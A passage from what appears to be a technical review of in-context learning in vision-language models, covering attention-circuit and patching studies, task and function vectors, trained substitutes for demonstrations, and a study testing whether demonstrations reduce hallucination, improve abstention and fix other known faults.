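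2. **Merge**: the label "negative" takes in that summary, so its vector now represents both the review and the label.
3. **Retrieve and copy**: the colon at the end of the query, which holds a summary of the new review, attends to labels with similar summaries and copies them.

To test this account, researchers cut the attention links that each step needs, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations and all links intact, the model classified 68.6% of sentences correctly.

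| Link removed | Change in accuracy | Change when removing as many random links |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Demonstration labels to the query's colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

All four links matter, but they can't be the only route. Without the last one, the query can't read the labels directly, yet accuracy was still 58.3%, above the zero-shot level of 50.7%. One way around the missing link is for the query's colon to attend to earlier colons, where the model has already computed its own guesses about the demonstrations. The merging step also seems to matter less than the account implies, unless other routes replace it.

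*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the process in more detail in three text models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which require task learning. In attention, each token has a key, which other tokens match against, and a value, which they copy. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write a sentence's class into the vector of the label that follows, where the class serves as the key. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with these keys and copy the matching labels.

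The evidence comes from patching, or copying internal vectors from one run of a model into another. Gao and Gao changed one demonstration so that its label followed a sentence of the opposite class. This cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 2.87 nats (a lead of 2 nats makes an answer about seven times as probable as the other). Copying only the labels' keys in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt into the original one reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. When they instead replaced the sentence with a different one of the same class, the lead changed by only 0.08 nats.

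Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that lower the score of the most recent label. Without these heads, the models became biased towards that label. Such a bias could produce the copying that Rostami's check is meant to detect in VLMs, but Gao and Gao studied only text.

### Induction with images

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer networks on artificial data that imitates two modalities. They first trained a network on one modality with 8,192 classes, then added the other through a projector. The added modality needed only 256 classes for good in-context learning, because the network already had an induction mechanism and only had to learn how to feed new inputs into it. When the researchers trained on both modalities from the start, variety in the second modality mattered more than variety in the first.

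In these networks, a poor match between the two modalities limited in-context learning, and adding a pretrained encoder helped. Huang and colleagues also examined a real VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its previous-token and induction heads largely overlapped with those of the language model it was built from, and disabling these heads lowered its in-context accuracy. So this VLM seems to have inherited much of its in-context learning ability from text.

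Different searches through a prompt may rely on different heads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B separately by how strongly they retrieve images and text from a long context. The top head for images ranked 118th for text, and the top head for text ranked 137th for images. But the tasks also differed, since one involved finding a number in a long document and the other involved finding an image, so modality may not be the only cause of the difference.

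### One puzzle in words and in pictures

Wang and Li looked for where in-context learning fails with images. They gave models their odd-one-out puzzle with four demonstrations, both as images and as sentences listing the items. The dataset has 2,000 puzzles, half about colour and half about shape. They used 1,000 as queries and drew the demonstrations from the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent.

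| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Images, no demonstrations | Text, four | Images, four | Gap with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 | 10.9 |

The puzzle is ambiguous without demonstrations, so even a model that perceives images perfectly should score only about 50% without them. With four demonstrations, every model scored higher on text than on images. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 32.5 points from image demonstrations and 30.5 from text ones, so the gap between its text and image scores did not grow. The other three models gained clearly less from images than from text.

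Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. In one, the model names the wrong attribute, such as a shape when the demonstrations call for a colour. In the other, it names the right attribute but the wrong item, such as "square" when the odd shape is a star. Both were more common with images. The first kind is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to infer the rule or may have inferred it but failed to apply it to the query.

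### Where the rule forms and where the model reads it

Wang and Li measured attention in every layer to distinguish between these possibilities. They began with each demonstration's label and divided its image into the odd item that the label describes, the other odd item, and everything else. If the label is "grey", for example, the described item might be a grey circle and the other a blue star.

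In the early layers, the label's attention is scattered over the image. In the middle layers it concentrates on the right item, and in the later layers it spreads out again. This concentration appears even when the model answers the query wrongly. Wang and Li conclude that models can infer from the demonstrations how labels relate to pictures, so the failure must often come later.

Wang and Li then followed the last token of the query, from which the model predicts its answer. In the middle layers, this token hardly attends to the demonstration labels or the items they describe. Its attention to them rises sharply only in the late layers, where, they say, the labels no longer represent the rule reliably. The answer then depends mostly on the query image.

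The researchers found a similar pattern for 50 questions from MM-Vet, a more realistic benchmark, after marking the relevant image regions by hand. In the middle layers, attention from the labels to the relevant regions was typically three to nine times as high as to the other regions. In Gemma-3-12B, attention from the query to the demonstrations was about ten times as high from layer 29 onwards as in layers 10 to 20.

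However, the delay may be normal. Gao and Gao found the same order in text models that do the task well, where middle layers write information to the labels and upper layers read it. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so a label can still hold earlier information after its attention shifts to other tokens. Cho and colleagues found that the content of a review became harder to recover from its label in the later layers of Llama 3 70B, but they also used text. Wang and Li traced only the image versions of their puzzles. To show that images cause the failure, they would have needed to trace the text versions too and compare the layers.

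### Flattening and boosting attention

Wang and Li also tested whether the models need focused attention. They made the attention over image tokens uniform, so that every part of an image got the same weight.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 45.2 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Four demonstrations | 69.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
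| Four, attention flattened | 45.4 | 52.2 | 50.6 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell to roughly the level without demonstrations, which Wang and Li take as proof that the focus in the middle layers causes the benefit. But the rows they compare may come from different tests. The four-demonstration baselines differ from those in the first comparison, most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 63.6% there and 69.1% here. They match the scores Wang and Li report for a separate test with 290 queries, while the top row matches the original test with 1,000. The change also probably broke Gemma-3-27B's output altogether, since it scored 0.0 and a model that had only lost the rule would still be right some of the time.

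The intervention, as described, may not have been limited to the demonstration images or the middle layers. If it also flattened attention over the query image, accuracy could have fallen because the model could no longer find the odd item there.

Their proposed remedy, Mapping-Guided Inference (MGI), works without training. It first finds the layer in which the labels attend most sharply to their images:

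`l* = argmin_l Σ_i Σ_h H(a_i,h,l)`, where `H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j`

Here a_i,h,l is the set of attention weights from label i to the regions of its image in head h and layer l, scaled to sum to 1. H is their entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few regions. For an image with four regions, equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59.

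MGI then picks out the image tokens that got more than 1.5 times the average attention from the label in that layer. In later layers, it multiplies the query's attention to these tokens by 2, or by 6 for natural photographs, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The paper's main text instead describes adding the label's attention to the query's, but this worked less well, according to an appendix.

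Across four models and four tests, MGI raised accuracy by 0 to 1.1 points. In six of the twelve comparisons on the 290-query tests, the gain was 0.34 or 0.35 points, equal to one more correct answer. DARA gained 5 to 8 points on similar tasks, although it needs some training. MGI more than doubled the time per query, from 0.80 to 1.72 seconds, including the search for the layer. Wang and Li present MGI as a probe of their explanation that failed transfer is the main bottleneck, but gains this small do little to confirm it.

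### What attention maps can prove

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each token when it gathers information. If a head gives an image no weight, it takes no information directly from that image, though it may still receive some through other tokens. A high weight doesn't prove that the image affects the output. The head multiplies each weight by the token's value, which may contain little useful information, and later layers may not use what the head adds or may cancel it. This fits the earlier finding that InstructBLIP attended strongly to demonstration images but sometimes wrote better captions when those images were replaced with black ones.

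A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In Gao and Gao's models, this unused attention goes to the first token. Dos Santos and colleagues saw a lot of attention at the start of the prompt in several VLMs, which may have the same cause. Averaging over heads can also hide the important ones. In an example that Wang and Li examined, only a few heads attended noticeably to the demonstrations.

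Even an attention head with a plausible pattern may not matter on its own. Gao and Gao identified six heads that attend from a label to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label. Disabling all six did no more damage than disabling six random heads from the same layers. The top twenty such heads together accounted for between 64% and 92% of the effect, so the effect is spread over many heads.

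Researchers could test Wang and Li's explanation more directly with a patching experiment, inserting the label vectors from the text version of a puzzle at the same labels in the image version. If the model then answered correctly, the image version's own label vectors must have lacked the rule. If it still failed, the problem would lie in how the model uses the labels or processes the query.

### A task as a vector

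Demonstrations can also be viewed as a push on the model's internal vectors. Let q be a token in the query, X the query's own tokens and D the tokens of the demonstrations. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, show that the output of one attention head can be split like this:

`A(q; D, X) = A(q; X) + μ · (A(q; D) − A(q; X))`

`μ = Z_D / (Z_D + Z_X)`

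A(q; X) is what the head would output without demonstrations, and A(q; D) is what it would output if it attended only to the demonstrations. Z_D is the sum of e^score over the demonstration tokens and Z_X is the same sum over the query tokens, so μ is the share of attention that the demonstrations get. Suppose A(q; X) is (2, 0), A(q; D) is (0, 4) and μ is 0.75. The demonstrations then add 0.75 × (−2, 4) = (−1.5, 3) to A(q; X), and the output is (0.5, 3).

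This is exact for a single attention head. If the push were similar for every query of a task, one could store it and leave out the demonstrations. Two methods developed for text models try this without training. A task vector is the last token's vector in one middle layer, recorded after the model processes a set of demonstrations. It replaces the corresponding vector when the model processes a new query. A function vector combines the average outputs of the heads that most affect the answer, and is added to the model's own vector.

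### Whether text and images give the same vector

If a model represents a task the same way whether it appears in text or pictures, a vector taken from text examples should also work on pictures. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested this on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's scientific name. They recorded a task vector from five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and inserted it into the model while it processed an image without any examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent. LLaVA-1.5 has no results with image examples because it can't learn from them.

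| Source of the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18 | 43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20 | 31 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Vector from text examples | 32 | 31 | 51 |

With no examples and no vector, the models scored 0% or 1%, so a vector from text carries the task over to images. The vector also did better than text examples in the prompt, with which models often described the picture instead of following the pattern.

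The text vector's apparent advantage over image examples is less certain. In Idefics2, it comes from one task, naming an animal's young, on which the text vector scored 62% and image examples scored 12%. Without that task, the text vector averages 48% and image examples average 49%.

Luo and colleagues also translated the vectors from the middle layers into the words they most resemble. For the capitals task, the top word was "headquarters" for both text and image examples. For the flavours of foods, text examples gave "flavor" and "taste", while image examples gave "yes", "none" and "anger". So the two forms produce similar but not identical vectors, and those from images are often noisier. This may help explain why the same examples work less well as images.

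Much of this shared representation probably comes from the language model. Vectors from the text-only models behind LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 worked at least as well on image queries as vectors from the VLMs themselves. But all six tasks rely on facts or associations a model could have learned in training, so a vector might only select a task the model already knows (task recognition). Luo and colleagues' results don't show that a vector can store a newly learned rule.

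Vectors can also represent relations between objects in a picture. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) gave OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B tasks such as naming the object above another one. They used prompts whose demonstrations showed no consistent relation, replaced one attention head's output with its average from consistent prompts, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Adding up the average outputs of the top heads gave a function vector that improved accuracy without demonstrations. Because these experiments change the model's internal activations and measure the effect, they provide causal evidence that attention maps can't.

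### Training the vector

Untrained vectors do badly on general visual question answering. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single extracted vector can't capture the many tasks this involves, such as counting and naming. Its method, the learnable in-context vector, trains one vector and one strength for each layer. For each training question, the model answers once with 32 random demonstrations and once with only the vectors. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities and raises the probability of the correct answer.

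MimIC, the method that Jiang, Fu and colleagues propose, follows the formula more closely. It gives every attention head its own vector v and computes its strength from the query:

`output = A(q; X) + μ(q) · v`

Training moves the internal vectors in each layer closer to those the model produces when it is given demonstrations, and again rewards correct answers. The next table compares the methods on IDEFICS-9B. The two trained methods used 1,000 training examples. VQAv2 and OK-VQA scores are percentages, and the COCO score measures captioning.

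| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| Function vector | 30.2 | 31.0 | 74.0 |
| Task vector | 43.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| Learnable in-context vector | 53.7 | 46.1 | 112.8 |
| MimIC | 59.6 | 52.1 | 114.9 |

With 8,000 training examples, Peng and colleagues' vectors also beat 32 demonstrations, scoring 58.5% on VQAv2 and 50.1% on OK-VQA with about a twenty-fifth of the computation per query. For MimIC, replacing each head's query-dependent strength with a fixed one lowered the VQAv2 score from 59.6% to 58.0%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on adapting to each question.

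These results show that trained vectors are a practical substitute for demonstrations, but they don't prove that demonstrations work by creating such a vector. Both methods also train on correct answers, so part of their gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning with very few parameters. On VQAv2, the model's internal vectors without demonstrations were an average distance of 43.0 from those with 32 demonstrations. MimIC reduced this distance only to 30.2, even though the model answered more questions correctly with MimIC than with the demonstrations.

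The two approaches also differ in how often they lead to object hallucination, mentioning an object that isn't in the image. Jiang and colleagues found such objects in 5.9% of IDEFICS-9B's captions without demonstrations, 16.8% with 32 demonstrations and 8.5% with MimIC. The captions mentioned about 43% of the objects in the image with either approach, compared with 31% without demonstrations, so more complete captions alone don't explain the extra hallucinations with 32 demonstrations.

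## Examples as a remedy for five known faults

IDEFICS-9B wrote higher-scoring captions with 32 demonstrations than with none, but it also mentioned more objects that weren't in the pictures. Task scores can therefore improve while behaviour gets worse. In *Beyond Task Performance*, Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) measured five faults of VLMs directly and tested whether demonstrations could correct them. Developers usually address such faults with further training, such as instruction tuning or training on human preferences, and demonstrations would take much less compute.

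The study, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, uses five tests based on the idea that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Fault | Quality it affects | Task | Dataset | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | Honest, harmless | Caption an image | COCO | CHAIR |
| Answering without knowing | Honest | Answer questions, some unrelated to the image | TDIUC | F1 score |
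| Weak compositionality | Helpful | Decide whether a caption fits an image | CREPE | Accuracy |
| Poor explanations | Helpful | Explain a given answer | VQA-X | CIDEr |
| Poor instruction following | Helpful | Describe, converse, answer complex questions | LLaVA | Rating by GPT-4 |

Harmlessness gets the least attention. It comes up only in connection with hallucination, because a false description could cause harm in a self-driving car or a hospital. None of the tests involves a harmful request.

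The ten models are six versions of OpenFlamingo and four of IDEFICS, with 3 to 80 billion parameters. All use Flamingo's cross-attention design, and four have some instruction tuning. Shukor and colleagues chose the demonstrations at random, gave no explicit instruction in the main tests, and repeated each experiment three times with different demonstrations. They published detailed scores mainly for the 9-billion-parameter models. "OpenFlamingo-9B" below means the second version of that model unless otherwise noted.

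### Hallucinated objects

CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with the objects that annotators marked in the image. It has two forms:

`CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions`

`CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned`

Suppose a model writes four captions that mention ten objects in total, and one caption includes a dog and a frisbee that aren't in the image. CHAIR_s is then 25% (one of four captions) and CHAIR_i is 20% (two of ten objects). Lower is better for both. The table lists both scores beside the captions' CIDEr scores.

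| Demonstrations | OpenFlamingo-9B: CIDEr | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | IDEFICS-9B: CIDEr | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 40.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 87.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 100.5 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 96.3 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 102.2 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 98.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 102.2 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 103.2 | 9.6 | 7.0 |

OpenFlamingo hallucinated less with four demonstrations than with none, but hallucination then rose with each further increase in demonstrations, while its CIDEr score kept improving. The share of mentioned objects that were wrong also rose, so the increase in hallucination can't be due only to captions mentioning more objects.

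Shukor and colleagues conclude that a few demonstrations reduce hallucination and that more make it worse, especially in smaller models. But the increase was small in three of the 9-billion-parameter models, so the evidence for it is less broad than their conclusion suggests. Between 4 and 32 demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B's hallucination score (CHAIR_s) rose by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeats. The score rose from 13.5% to 14.1% for the first version of OpenFlamingo-9B and from 3.8% to 3.9% for the instruction-tuned IDEFICS-9B.

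Whether the first four demonstrations helped IDEFICS-9B depends on the baseline. Its zero-shot scores in the table come from a prompt with no examples, and compared with those scores, hallucination nearly doubled with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo's zero-shot scores come from Flamingo's version of "zero-shot", which includes two examples without their images. With that prompt, 31.4% of IDEFICS-9B's captions contained a hallucinated object, so four complete demonstrations look like a large improvement. The two captions without images may have led the model to write captions that had little to do with the query image.

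The study does not establish why more demonstrations increased hallucination in OpenFlamingo. The model's cross-attention does not let the query's words attend to the demonstration images. A plausible explanation is therefore that the model learns from the 32 captions which objects such captions usually mention, and then mentions them whether or not they are in the query image.

Telling the model not to hallucinate didn't help either. When Shukor and colleagues instructed the first version of OpenFlamingo-9B not to include any object that wasn't in the image, CHAIR_s rose at every number of demonstrations, reaching 15.3% with 32. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference. With 32 demonstrations, the instruction-tuned IDEFICS-9B hallucinated in 3.9% of captions, compared with 9.6% for the base version.

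### Questions that have no answer in the image

TDIUC is a visual question-answering dataset that includes "absurd" questions, which have nothing to do with the image. An example is "Are these sheep likely to be feeling hot or cool?", which one model answered with "hot". The right response is a keyword, "doesnotapply". Shukor and colleagues used 8,000 questions, about 22% of them absurd, and measured abstention with the F1 score:

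`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

P is precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were right. R is recall, the share of absurd questions on which it abstained. A model that always abstained would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.22, which gives an F1 of 36%.

| Demonstrations | OpenFlamingo-9B: accuracy on all questions | F1 | IDEFICS-9B: accuracy on all questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
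| 0 | 40.2 | 29.0 | 42.8 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 51.9 | 47.5 |
| 16 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| 32 | 46.6 | 56.4 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

This is the clearest success in the study, but part of it probably comes from the model learning the keyword. About a fifth of random demonstrations contain "doesnotapply", so a prompt with four random demonstrations has a 37% chance of not including the keyword. With 32, that chance is well under 1%. A user who deliberately included two absurd questions among four demonstrations might get much of the benefit without a long prompt.

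In a separate test with the first version of OpenFlamingo-9B, Shukor and colleagues instructed the model to reply with the keyword "doesnotapply" when the answer was unknown or the question irrelevant. Without demonstrations, this instruction raised F1 from 25.6% to 32.2%. With 32 demonstrations, F1 was about 64% with or without the instruction. So the examples taught the model something about when to abstain that the instruction alone did not.

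The demonstrations also made IDEFICS-9B abstain too often. Shukor and colleagues report that, with 32 demonstrations, it correctly classified 81.8% of questions as absurd or answerable. A model that never abstained would get 78%. Combined with the F1 score, and assuming that exactly 22% of questions were absurd, this accuracy implies that IDEFICS-9B abstained on about 86% of the absurd questions and about 19% of the answerable ones. The same calculation gives 27% and 12% with four demonstrations. For the instruction-tuned version with 32 demonstrations, it gives about 71% and 7%, so that version caught fewer absurd questions but refused far fewer answerable ones.

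### Captions with one thing wrong

Compositionality means that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they combine. "A dog under a table" and "a dog on a table" differ by one word and describe different pictures. *CREPE* (2022) is a benchmark of correct captions and altered ones. The simplest alterations change one object, attribute or relation, while compound alterations join two phrases that each contain a change. The original task is to pick the right caption for an image. Shukor and colleagues instead showed models one caption at a time and asked whether it described the image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

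| Demonstrations | OpenFlamingo-9B: one change | Compound | IDEFICS-9B: one change | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9 | 60.8 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 55.7 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 64.3 |
| 8 | 53.3 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 71.6 |
| 16 | 54.3 | 69.7 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| 32 | 52.2 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 86.4 |

Demonstrations hardly affected how accurately the models judged captions with one altered detail, even though the demonstrations included both correct and altered captions. The models did very well when the wrong captions were taken from random other images, so they understood the task but couldn't reliably tell when a single detail was wrong.

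The large gains on compound alterations look more encouraging, but a model could achieve them without checking the picture. The altered captions tend to be longer than the correct ones, and some are clumsy or make no sense. With enough labelled examples, a model can learn to reject captions with these traits rather than captions that don't match the picture.

*SugarCrepe* (2023) removes many of these clues by having a language model write the wrong captions, which replace, swap or add details. All the models did poorly on it, including the 80-billion-parameter versions of IDEFICS, which had seemed better than the others on CREPE. Shukor and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent advantage of size to biases in CREPE.

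### Explanations and instructions

VQA-X pairs questions about images with explanations written by people. Each demonstration contained an image, a question, the correct answer and the explanation. For the query, the model received everything except the explanation, which it had to write. IDEFICS-9B's CIDEr score rose from 67.4 without demonstrations to 80.1 with four and 90.2 with 32. OpenFlamingo-9B scored 56.2, 61.4 and 80.5 with the same numbers of demonstrations. With demonstrations, IDEFICS-80B beat the best fine-tuned system.

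CIDEr is a weak measure of explanation quality because it counts wording that overlaps with human explanations. Demonstrations show the length and phrasing of those explanations, so a model can score higher by imitating them without giving better reasons. The test also can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's own reasoning, because the prompt supplied the answer to be explained and the model didn't work it out.

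Shukor and colleagues tested instruction following with requests from the LLaVA dataset for detailed descriptions, conversation and answers to complex questions. The demonstrations were always of the same kind as the query. Models that had no instruction tuning gave short descriptions when they saw no demonstrations, even if the request was for a detailed one. Adding demonstrations made responses longer and more elaborate and raised their ratings, though the researchers call the improvement marginal.

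Much of that improvement doesn't require pictures. Two examples with their images removed already produced relatively high ratings, which fits earlier work that used examples to align text-only models. The rating method also favours style. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers from captions and object positions, and a text-only GPT-4 graded the responses against them. The grader couldn't see the images, and the longer responses sometimes contained serious hallucinations or contradicted the picture.

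### Three other ways to use examples

Shukor and colleagues also changed what each demonstration contains, hoping to get more out of the same models. They took the first idea from Chain of Hindsight, a training method in which a model learns from good and bad responses labelled as such. Their version puts both into the prompt:

`(I_1, Q_1, good: G_1, bad: B_1), ..., (I_n, Q_n, good: G_n, bad: B_n), (I_q, Q_q, good:)`

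I is an image, Q is a question with its correct answer, G is a human explanation, and B is an explanation the model wrote earlier with 32 ordinary demonstrations. The prompt ends with the label for a good response, so the model should write one next. The contrast might show the model what to avoid, although the "bad" explanations aren't necessarily bad.

The second method, Self-Correcting ICL, addresses abstention in two steps:

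1. `(I_1, Q_1, Y_1), ..., (I_n, Q_n, Y_n), (I_q, Q_q)` gives an ordinary answer.
2. `(I_1, T, Q_1, Z_1), ..., (I_m, T, Q_m, Z_m), (I_q, T, Q_q)` gives "yes" or "no".

T prompts the model to judge whether the following question can be answered from the image, and each Z is the correct yes or no. If the model answers "no" in this second step, "doesnotapply" replaces its first answer. The rule can only remove answers, so it can't restore one that the model wrongly withheld. The second step can also introduce a new error. In one published case, the model first answered that a metal rack was made of wood, then wrongly judged the question unanswerable, so "doesnotapply" replaced one wrong response with another.

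Multitask ICL puts two tasks into every demonstration:

`(I_1, Q_1, Y_1, T, Z_1), ..., (I_n, Q_n, Y_n, T, Z_n), (I_q, Q_q)`

For abstention, the model answers the question and judges whether the question is relevant to the image. For explanations, it gives an answer and continues with "because". The hope is that doing one task helps the model with the other.

In the table, the number before each arrow is the score with ordinary demonstrations, and the number after it is the score with the new method.

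| Method and measure | Model | 4 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad responses, explanation CIDEr | OpenFlamingo-9B | 61.4 → 70.8 | 80.5 → 73.2 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 80.1 → 82.2 | 90.2 → 92.2 |
| Second question, abstention F1 | OpenFlamingo-9B | 28.3 → 47.3 | 56.4 → 59.9 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 32.0 → 49.6 | 67.5 → 69.0 |
| Two tasks, abstention F1 | OpenFlamingo-9B | 28.3 → 30.0 | 56.4 → 59.1 |
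| | IDEFICS-9B | 32.0 → 37.8 | 67.5 → 67.6 |
| Two tasks, explanation CIDEr | OpenFlamingo-9B | 61.4 → 67.6 | 80.5 → 76.4 |
| | IDEFICS-9B | 80.1 → 81.1 | 90.2 → 85.9 |

These figures come from the raw scores, because several of the differences printed in the study don't match them. For example, OpenFlamingo's F1 rises from 56.4% to 59.9%, but the printed difference is a loss of 1.6 points.

Most of the benefit is gone by 32 demonstrations, and some of it becomes a loss. Showing good and bad responses lowered OpenFlamingo's score by 7.3 points. Doing two tasks at once lowered both models' explanation scores, though the comparison is a little unfair because the models now had to explain their own answers, right or wrong. The exception is the instruction-tuned IDEFICS-9B, whose explanation score rose from 94.3 to 104.7 with 32 demonstrations.

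The biggest gain in the table, from asking a second question, is also less useful than it looks, because the second step always used 32 demonstrations, even when the first used four. IDEFICS-9B reached an F1 of 49.6% with 36 demonstrations in total, while 32 ordinary ones in a single prompt gave 67.5%. Splitting 32 demonstrations equally between the steps gave 62.6%, still lower than the single prompt. For OpenFlamingo-9B, the equal split and the single prompt gave almost the same F1. A user with 32 labelled examples therefore has little reason to ask twice.

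Multitask ICL had mixed effects elsewhere. With 32 demonstrations, it lowered IDEFICS-9B's accuracy on all TDIUC questions from 61.9% to 58.5%, while F1 barely changed. Shukor and colleagues also had the model list the objects in each image as well as caption it. With 32 demonstrations, this cut hallucination in IDEFICS-9B from 9.6% to 7.7% of captions but raised it in OpenFlamingo-9B from 9.0% to 10.7%. On CREPE, listing objects raised OpenFlamingo-9B's accuracy on compound alterations from 69.7% to 88.5% with 16 demonstrations. It made no difference on single alterations, so the model had probably just become better at spotting odd captions.

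### Later tests of hallucination

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MIBench*, tested demonstrations on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in an image. This format avoids the problem of caption style. With more demonstrations, the instruction-tuned versions of IDEFICS and Idefics2 improved slightly, and the other models got worse. These results are consistent with Shukor and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations are a poor remedy for hallucination and that instruction tuning helps.

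Liu and colleagues also found a possible cause when they took 500 questions about objects absent from the image and added a second image that contained the object. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 31.6%, and Qwen-VL's fell from 89.2% to 26.8%. Mantis, which had been trained on prompts with several images, fell only from 91.2% to 83.6%. The extra image wasn't a demonstration, but demonstration images could confuse a model in the same way. This can't explain the errors in OpenFlamingo's captions, because its cross-attention is restricted, but it could matter in models that put all their visual tokens in one sequence.

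Jiang and colleagues found hallucinated objects in 16.8% of IDEFICS-9B's captions with 32 demonstrations, but in only 7.2% with 4, 7.0% with 8 and 7.7% with 16. (The labels of the two CHAIR measures seem to be swapped in one of their tables, so these figures follow the other table.) The share of real objects that the captions mentioned hardly changed between 16 and 32 demonstrations, going from 42.1% to 42.6%.

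Shukor and colleagues saw no such jump in the same model. Both studies found that going from 4 to 16 demonstrations made little difference, but their results differ at 32. Shukor and colleagues point out that the web pages used in training contain far fewer than 32 images, so a prompt that long may be outside what the model was trained on. If so, the effect might be weaker in models with more training on long prompts.

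Recent CHAIR scores can't settle this, because researchers now usually test models on long descriptions instead of one-sentence COCO captions. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, asked for detailed descriptions and allowed up to 512 tokens, since hallucinations often come late in a long text. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same limit. A longer description has many more chances to include a wrong object, so a newer model can have a higher CHAIR_s without being less reliable.

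### Harder tests of abstention

Absurd questions are the easy case. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test questions that fit the image but can't be answered from it, or questions that require knowledge the model lacks. Newer benchmarks cover more of these cases. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, a 2026 dataset paper, the most common problems among 926 unanswerable questions are that the relevant detail is too small or blurred (52%) or hidden from view (44%). The thing asked about is absent in only 9.5%. *From Knowing to Abstaining* trains models to abstain on such questions instead of showing them demonstrations.

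*Dr. No* (2026) steers a model's internal features and uses multiple-choice tests, including MM-UPD. In MM-UPD, the right option may be missing, all the options may be of the wrong kind, or the question may not fit the image. Learning from demonstrations to reject irrelevant questions would not obviously help a model when the question fits the image and only the right option is missing.

*VisionTrap* (2025) supports the idea that models need a clear way to abstain. In preliminary tests, models often identified a question as unanswerable in their reasoning but then gave a confident wrong answer. The researchers therefore told them to output the number 5 when they would otherwise give an uncertain answer. Although this is an instruction rather than a demonstration, it gives the model a specific way to abstain, as "doesnotapply" does.

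These newer studies don't show whether 32 demonstrations would improve abstention in a current model as much as they did in IDEFICS-9B. There is more direct evidence for errors caused by training priors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tests up to 32 demonstrations on Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 235 billion parameters and on four other recent model families. It averages over ten fixed sets of demonstrations for each task and setting, whereas Shukor and colleagues used three random draws.

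## When examples make a model trust the image over its training

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, by Kun Wang and colleagues at Princeton University, opens with an example in which a VLM is shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs the animal has. With no demonstrations, the model answers "2". After demonstrations of other animals, including some with an unusual number of legs, such as a five-legged dog, it answers "3".

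The wrong answer comes from the model's expectation that birds have two legs. This is a training prior, a regularity learned in training that biases an answer. The Princeton researchers call "2" the prior answer and call "3" the grounded answer because the image supports it. An image is prior-consistent when these answers agree, as they do for an ordinary peacock, and prior-conflicting when they differ. A prior-consistent image can't show whether a model used it, because recalling that peacocks have two legs gives the same answer as counting the legs in the image.

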